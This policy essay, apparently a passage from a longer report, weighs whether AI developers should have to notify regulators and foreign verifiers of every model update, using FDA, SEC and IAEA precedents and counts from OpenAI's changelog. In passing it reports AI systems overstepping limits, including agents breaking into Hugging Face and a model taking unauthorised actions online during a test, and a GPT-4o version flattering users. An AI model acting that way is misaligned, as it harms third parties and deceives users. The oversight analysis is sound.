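Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how this worked for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (how often it correctly identifies patients with and without the disease). The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

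Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA published its final guidance only in December of that year, so the low figure may be due more to manufacturers' unfamiliarity with the plans than to reluctance.

Under a similar scheme, OpenAI could have filed one plan for its repeated updates to GPT-4o's personality, with minimum scores for refusing dangerous requests, and then sent the authority a version name and a set of results with each update. This would limit the number of full reports and give the verifier comparable scores. The FDA's rules would also help with gradual change. A company seeking clearance for a new device based on its similarity to an existing one that has a plan must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised,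 before any updates under the plan. If a registry likewise measured its 20% threshold from the last complete entry, a company could no longer make four successive increases of 19% without triggering it.

Fibresolve answers one medical question, so its developers can define success before they retrain it. People use chatbots for so many tasks that a plan would have to list every behaviour an update must not damage. If OpenAI had filed such a plan in 2024, the plan would probably have omitted flattery, and the April 2025 update would have complied with it. The FDA can also refuse to let a device onto the market, but the American state laws on frontier AI give no authority a comparable power to approve each model. A plan under those laws would be a promise about future tests, and a developer that broke it would not lose any approval.

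### Who receives it

A public notice of a coming update would reveal to competitors what a company was about to release. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep sensitive parts of the registry confidential. They also wouldn't ask at first where training data came from, because they expect developers would resist the question and delay the whole registry. Notifying only an authority would meet most of the commercial objection, but it would leave customers and outside researchers uninformed.

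The risk that advance notice will help attackers is harder to deal with. If a company announced on September 1 that it would fix a weakness in its cyberattack classifier on October 1, attackers would have a month to find the weakness. The SEC faced this problem with the systems that exchanges use to detect market abuse. Exchanges normally have to tell their members about disruptions, but the SEC exempted faults in surveillance systems because knowing about them could encourage abusive trading. Exchanges still have to report these faults to the SEC. AI regulators could treat faults in safety classifiers the same way. Companies would report them in full to the regulator and tell the public only after the repair is complete.

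Sending every notice to everyone would also make the important ones easy to miss. Firms warned the SEC that exchange members would become "immunized" to constant reports, and the final rule is narrower than the proposal. An exchange notifies all members only of major disruptions. For most others, it notifies the members it reasonably believes were affected. Disruptions with little or no impact go into a quarterly summary for the SEC. An AI developer already knows which customers use each model ID, so it could target its notices the same way. It would also need to notify verifiers, who may not be customers.

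### Urgent repairs

A fixed notice period would sometimes keep a harmful model in service. On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began replacing a flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. If it had been required to give 30 days' notice of any change to the weights, users would have had the flattering version until May 28.

Part of the solution is to exempt a return to a version that the developer has already reported, since a verifier may well have tested it. Car makers must likewise be able to restore a vehicle's previous software if an update fails, according to UL. But the system prompt that OpenAI wrote on the Sunday evening was new, so an exemption for rollbacks alone would not have covered it.

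The SEC's proposal had a broader exception. In "exigent circumstances", an exchange could have given notice as early as reasonably practicable, even by telephone, and followed an oral notice with a written one within 24 hours. The SEC dropped this exception from the final rule because quarterly reporting made it unnecessary. Under that system, an exchange doesn't have to wait before making a change, and it includes any emergency repair in its next report.

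The Future Society wants to encourage safety updates, which suggests exempting them from notice rules, but an update labelled as a safety fix can still cause problems. The same article recalls the CrowdStrike failure, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike makes security software, so a rule that exempted anything described as a security fix would have exempted that update too. Similarly, a stricter classifier can block legitimate medical questions or send more of a tester's requests to a substitute model. It makes sense to let developers release safety fixes without a waiting period, but if they didn't have to report them, verifiers would see unexplained changes in the behaviour they measure.

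Developers would also be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent. When an exchange delays telling members about an intrusion because disclosure would endanger its systems or an investigation, it must record its reasons so that the SEC can check for misuse of the exception. It must also tell the members once the danger has passed. A similar rule for AI would at least have clarified OpenAI's shutdown notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave half the warning it had promised and did not mention the safety exception.

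Faults need a different deadline, because the developer can't give notice of them in advance. The SEC first proposed that an exchange's duties begin when a responsible employee "becomes aware" of a problem. Firms objected that they would have to report before they understood what had happened. Under the final rule, the duties begin when such an employee has "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a reportable event has occurred, and exchanges must have procedures for bringing suspected problems to that person quickly. Under this standard, Anthropic's duties in 2025 would have begun at some point between the first complaints about Claude's replies and the diagnosis, though its engineers and a regulator might well disagree about the day.

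### Penalties and refusal

In each of these fields, the strength of the penalty depends on what the regulator controls. Under the December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, a device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded if its maker departed from the authorised plan. The FDA can have such a device seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Car makers cannot get a vehicle approved without an approved update system.

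McKernon and colleagues would fine AI developers a percentage of their annual turnover and require other companies to use only registered models. The second measure might matter more. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, and losing access to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's customers would cost far more. A cloud company can easily check that a model's name is in a register, but it would have more trouble noticing that the developer had retrained the model under the same name, unless the register also held a hash of the weights and the cloud company loaded the file itself.

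The IAEA cannot close a market to a government that stops giving notice, as Iran did. Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, shortly after its secret enrichment plant at Natanz was discovered. It later argued that it was not bound by the new version because its parliament had never ratified it, and in 2011 an Iranian official called the Code "merely a suggestion", as South Asian Voices recounts. The IAEA answered that a country can't change or suspend such an arrangement on its own. Iran stopped applying the modified Code on February 23, 2021, describing it as a voluntary measure under the 2015 nuclear deal, from which the United States had withdrawn. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran was still the only country with significant nuclear activities under full safeguards that did not apply the modified Code. The agency had received no early design information about the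 new reactors that Iran had publicly announced.

An earlier dispute more closely resembles a model changing under the same name. Iran substantially changed how its enrichment plant at Fordow produced highly enriched uranium, and did not tell the IAEA beforehand. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, the IAEA said this undermined its ability to adjust its safeguards at the plant, and that it had increased the frequency and intensity of its checks there. It could do this because Fordow was a declared site that its inspectors were already visiting.

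## Whether notices would give foreign verifiers a workable list

To check AI models as the IAEA checked Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, a foreign verifier would need a declared list to start from and enough staff to check its entries. No law yet produces a public list of this kind, but anyone can build one for a single developer from its changelog.

### Fifty weeks of OpenAI models

The count below uses OpenAI's changelog from December 1, 2025 to November 15, 2026. It covers models that answer in text and leaves out those for speech, images and video. A new fixed ID counts once, when OpenAI releases it. An alias counts each time OpenAI releases or re-points it, but only if the model behind it has no other published name. A change under an existing ID counts once for every ID it affects.

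| Kind of entry | What the changelog records | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| New fixed ID | gpt-5.1-codex-max; gpt-5.2 and its Codex variant; gpt-5.3-codex; four GPT-5.4 models; two GPT-5.5 models; four GPT-5.6 models; five GPT-6 models; two GPT-6.1 models; gpt-rosalind-research | 22 |
| Alias released or re-pointed | gpt-5.2-chat-latest twice; gpt-5.3-chat-latest twice; chat-latest five times | 9 |
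| Change under an existing ID | gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.2-codex in February; gpt-5.4 in March; gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna in September | 5 |

That makes 36 versions in 50 weeks, or about 37 a year. Other reasonable counting rules give similar totals. Five of the 36 were changes under existing IDs, and three changelog entries covered them, so counting those changes by entry gives 34. Including three more aliases would give 39, but gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, and the two Daybreak aliases for security researchers appear to point to models already on the list.

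OpenAI's changelog never recorded the release of at least one model, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview. A verifier who relied on the changelog would have first learned that this hacking model existed on November 5, when OpenAI announced the model's retirement on its deprecations page. A legal duty to report every release would prevent such omissions.

The way OpenAI divides its products would be harder for a duty to cover. In April 2026, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for each answer, under its own ID. In July it made Pro a mode of the GPT-5.6 models, and it now tells customers of the older gpt-5-pro to switch to gpt-6.1-sol with that mode turned on. This change removed one entry per generation from the list, although customers could still buy much the same thing.

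### How many evaluators the list would need

Suppose an institute evaluates *V* versions a year and each evaluation occupies one team for *w* weeks. A team here means enough people to run all the institute's tests on one model. The number of teams it needs is

$$\text{teams}=\frac{V\times w}{52}$$

Published evaluation times vary widely. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them from company documents using an AI model and spot checks, so the figures should be treated with some caution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and Opus 4.6 for three working days. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a week for each model. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk.

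The table uses CAISI's one week and the Code's four weeks. Its last three rows also depend on the assumptions that OpenAI changes ChatGPT's system prompt once a month, that each model has five reasoning levels, and that each model has two sets of safeguards, one for the public and one for approved users.

| What counts as a version | Versions a year | Teams at one week each | Teams at four weeks each |
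|---|---|---|---|
| New fixed IDs | 23 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus aliases and changes under existing IDs | 37 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| The same, plus ChatGPT's system prompts | 49 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Each of those at five reasoning levels | 247 | 4.8 | 19 |
| Each of those with two sets of safeguards | 494 | 9.5 | 38 |

The assumption about reasoning levels is fairly modest, since OpenAI's changelog has at different times listed levels called none, minimal, medium, xhigh and max, as well as Pro mode. Two sets of safeguards may be too few, because OpenAI's security researchers can apply for either of two Daybreak tiers, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also describes several access levels. The system prompts are the least certain part because the changelog doesn't record them. Businesses write their own prompts on the API, so there would be no end to counting them.

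The one-week column is probably too optimistic. The company decides how long testers get before a launch, and that may be less time than they need. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It decided against a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop.

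Even 37 versions a year is a lot compared with what governments test now. The UK AI Security Institute reported studying more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year across all developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If four other developers each released as many versions as OpenAI, a verifier would have about 187 to test each year. At four weeks per version, it would need 14 teams, and more if it tested each reasoning level separately.

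### When one result can stand for another

A verifier can reduce this work by testing one model thoroughly and checking that others resemble it. OpenAI groups its models this way. In September 2026, it covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to its safety document for GPT-6 Astra instead of writing new documents. A week later, it added another appendix for "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

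For the 22 fixed IDs, one possible rule is to evaluate the strongest general model of each generation, together with every model that OpenAI trained specially for programming, hacking or biology. That leaves thirteen full evaluations:

- six general models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol;
- three Codex models for programming;
- two Cyber models for security research;
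- two Rosalind models for biology.

The other nine IDs are mostly smaller or cheaper relatives, such as gpt-5.4-nano. Together with the nine alias events and the five changes under existing IDs, they make 23 versions that would get a short comparison. Let *G* be the number of full evaluations a year and *c* the weeks needed for a comparison:

$$\text{teams}=\frac{G\times w+(V-G)\times c}{52}$$

Assuming a full evaluation takes four weeks and a comparison takes one day, the verifier would need about 1.1 teams for OpenAI instead of 2.9. Thirteen full evaluations would still take up most of the British institute's yearly capacity, based on its historical rate of about 15 systems a year.

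The saving depends on whether the comparisons justify the grouping. In tests for dangerous abilities, if GPT-6 Astra fails at a kind of attack, the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna will probably fail too. But if Astra succeeds, that is only weak evidence about Luna, so the verifier has to test Luna separately or assume it would also succeed.

Even the first half of that argument can fail, because a stronger model isn't stronger at everything. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with earlier models. o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions when it had ten tries at each, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. But on the UK institute's tasks that a technical person without security training could manage, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model solved 90%. A verifier who had tested only o1 would have underestimated what the earlier models could do on those tasks.

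The two institutes wrote that an updated o1 might give different results and that they made no claims about other versions. They had reason to be cautious, because the early version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release.

For refusals, the verifier would need to know that the two versions have the same classifiers and access rules, and then compare their behaviour. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, since a test with few questions rarely finds one. The verifier should choose the largest difference she could tolerate, δ, and show that the real difference is probably smaller. If both versions refuse a share *p* of requests, the number she needs to send to each is about

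$$n\approx\frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The two constants give her an 80% chance of confirming that two identical versions match, and at most a 5% chance of accepting two that differ by δ or more. If the models refuse 90% of harmful requests and δ is five percentage points, she needs to send each version about 620 requests, which a computer can do in an afternoon. If a long attack simulation succeeds 45% of the time and δ is ten points, she needs about 420 attempts with each version, far more than institutes run today.

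The tasks used to compare versions also have to be hard enough to reveal differences. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of narrow hacking tasks in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt. Two versions of such a model could both score 100% on those tasks and still differ widely on harder ones.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

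AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in its attack simulations. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

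Both sets of results appeared under the name Claude Mythos Preview, so a verifier whose list included only that name would have one row for two models. This doesn't mean that Anthropic broke its promise about model IDs, because the promise doesn't cover product names or checkpoints that the company gives to testers.

Success in 60% of attempts looks like a large improvement on 30%. Whether ten attempts on each side can establish it is a matter for Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Between them, the two checkpoints succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts. If they were equally able, those nine successes would be scattered over the 20 attempts at random, and the probability that exactly *k* of them belong to the first checkpoint would be

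$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}$$

If the two models were identical, the probability of a split at least as uneven as three against six would be 0.37. With a first score of three, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes out of ten to reach the usual 5% significance level.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed a little over 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so one comparison on one simulation could have used about 8 billion tokens.

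AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was more capable, since that checkpoint completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed it. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model. It knew to look for a change because it knew the checkpoint was newer. A tester who didn't know this and had only the scores from The Last Ones could reasonably have attributed the difference to luck.

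Comparisons between companies' models also have to specify which Mythos Preview checkpoint they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims have cited GPT-5.5 as equal to Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which matches the first checkpoint's score but is half the newer one's.

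Testers fairly often receive more than one checkpoint of a model. According to miclchen, Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 within three days, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, assessed two of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's public list of model IDs shows these intermediate checkpoints. To match a tester's report to a public model, a verifier would need the developer to number each checkpoint and say which one it released.

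### Models missing from a public list

The models that worry governments most may never appear in a public changelog. A developer can use a model internally for months before customers can buy it. OpenAI's changelog lists GPT-6 Astra from September 3, 2026, but by then OpenAI had already described training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and adding monitoring to stop it from acting without authorisation. California requires confidential risk summaries for models used internally, but these don't go to foreign verifiers.

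A company can also run a model internally without the safeguards that customers get. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested the case again and said that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the attack. The agents were therefore evidently running in a configuration that customers couldn't use, and a list of public versions would not have included it.

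Some models are available only to approved customers. Four of the 22 fixed IDs in OpenAI's changelog, for two Cyber models and two Rosalind models, need special approval. A public list can include these, but it would help less with variants made for testing. The Decoder reports that companies give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and a government's most alarming findings may come from a version with no public name.

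Customers create further versions when they fine-tune a model on their own data. OpenAI is phasing this out on its service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to create new versions from January 6, 2027. Versions already created will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of fine-tuned versions but could easily give it to a regulator. However, the customer's training data, which determines how the new version behaves, may be confidential.

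Nobody could list all the modified copies of open-weight models, because anyone can change the published weights on a private computer without the developer knowing. A register could record the original release and any modified versions that large companies sell. For the rest, a verifier would have to estimate how much someone could change the model with modest effort, and treat that as a property of the original.

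### Access to the listed version

In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5, which a good list would have marked as out of date. Anthropic had given it that access after launching Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA would have learned from a notice of the newer release that its findings applied to the previous version, but it would still have had no way to test the current one.

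Britain's institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* explained that the institute couldn't become an ordinary customer afterwards because every organisation with access at the time was in the United States. Later that month, ITPro reported that the institute would not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models.

An institute can pay to test a generally available model like GPT-6 Sol after release, but only with the public safeguards in place. Some tests require more access. In August 2026 AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber test. According to Dünya, Anthropic replied that the model's restrictions had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access. A tester with a normal account could not have set up that experiment.

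A foreign verifier with special access also has to connect the model she tested with the one that customers use. If a developer lets her test a version on a private endpoint before launch, she can save several thousand of its replies to harmless questions. After the launch, she can send the same questions to the public endpoint through an ordinary account and compare the two sets of replies using one of the tests for unannounced changes. If they differ, she has grounds to ask the developer for an explanation. If they match, she can rule out a very different model, though not a light retraining.

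She would have to run this comparison repeatedly, from an account the developer doesn't associate with her, because the developer could otherwise serve the approved version only to her. The comparison wouldn't work for Mythos 5.1, because she can't get an ordinary account for it. It is also a better check on the weights than on the safeguards, because harmless questions wouldn't reveal a looser classifier.

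Alternatively, someone the foreign verifier trusts could look inside the company. The auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 could compare a hash of the weights on a public server with the hash of the version the verifier tested. But the auditor reports on compliance with Illinois law, so a foreign government would have to negotiate for the hash comparison.

### Channels between governments

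Governments have cooperated on testing models for longer than they have discussed notices. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to make their institutes' testing compatible, and they had run several joint exercises by that autumn, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. By then, ten institutes had joined an international network. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good evaluation practice and share research findings.

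These agreements concern methods and results, and AISI's descriptions of them include no promise by one government to tell another when a company updates a model. They also depend on cooperation from the companies and the US government. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the United States would review the most advanced models. The Trump administration has an AI security framework but has declined to publish it, despite requests from organisations on the left and right. Foreign governments therefore can't tell from public documents whether companies report updates under it.

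The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A routine retraining wouldn't obviously belong in a channel for things that have gone wrong, and even the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users might not have counted as an incident. The two governments could add notices of new versions later, which might be easier to negotiate than access, since each side could begin with what its companies already publish.

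McKernon and colleagues propose national registers, which would need no treaty at first. They want the registers to follow international standards so that governments can exchange information, and they expect this to speed up joint responses to emergencies. But sensitive entries would stay confidential, so a foreign verifier might receive only a version's name and release date.

The closest thing to a working channel for updates is the Model Report that American signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send to the AI Office in Brussels, which in this respect is already a foreign verifier of American models. The companies send these reports because they want to sell in Europe. A government with a smaller market might have to ask the AI Office to share them, and the companies would probably object that the reports contain trade secrets.

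### The case for a duty to notify

A duty to list every change to a model's weights would give a foreign institute reason to suspect a breach when the model's replies shift and the changelog mentions nothing. Today, such a shift doesn't necessarily mean the developer has done anything wrong. Under the duty, the institute could ask the developer to show that only the serving stack had changed. It would no longer have to find every version itself, because a single well-documented gap would cast doubt on the whole list.

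The verifier also wouldn't have to test everything. Suppose a developer submits 36 entries a year and describes four of them falsely, for example by calling a major retraining a repair. If the verifier picks 12 entries at random, the probability that she picks at least one of the false ones is

$$1-\frac{\binom{32}{12}}{\binom{36}{12}}\approx 0.82$$

The developer doesn't know which 12 entries the verifier will choose, so each false entry is a considerable risk. This works only if her tests expose false descriptions. If they do so half the time, her chance of catching the developer at least once falls to about 52%. That might still deter a company with a lot to lose, and she could try again the following year.

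A list would also contain information that outsiders can't get by testing. A developer knows which versions share weights, which checkpoint it gave to which tester, and when it repaired an image encoder. With one line on each, a verifier could group the versions sensibly and know which results to discard. In the Mythos Preview tests, knowing there were two checkpoints was more useful than ten expensive attempts with each. Roughly one team per large developer is a small cost for a government that takes the risk seriously.

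### The case against relying on one

Opponents can accept all of these numbers and still object that they cover the wrong models. A developer required to list its public versions could comply and still do its most dangerous work on models it never releases. A model that automates hacking is useful to its developer, and perhaps to the developer's government, even if it is never sold. The verifier would then have a complete and accurate list of the models that matter less, and politicians might be more reassured by it than they should be.

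The developer also decides what counts as a separate entry. It can turn a separate model into a setting, as OpenAI did with Pro, or fix a model without changing its ID. A strict legal definition would limit this, but the stricter the definition, the longer the list. A rule that captured each change in safeguards would give the verifier a list closer to 494 versions than to 37. If the rule covered only changes to weights, it would miss the changes that most often affect refusals.

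The tests may not keep up with the models either. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The institute is building harder simulations, some with active defenders. Each time it replaces a test, it has to run the new one on older versions to compare them with the latest model, but developers will have retired some of those versions.

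The objection about boundaries is easier to answer. Verifiers interested in dangerous abilities can accept a list of weights and test each set at its highest reasoning setting, with the safeguards off. They would give up certifying what every product refuses, but that needs continual monitoring anyway. The objection about internal models cannot be met if the duty begins at public release. If it began earlier, for example when a developer first lets its own staff use a new set of weights for real work, the list would include models like Astra before their launch. But verifiers would have no endpoint on which to test those models, and no customers to tell them if an entry was missing.
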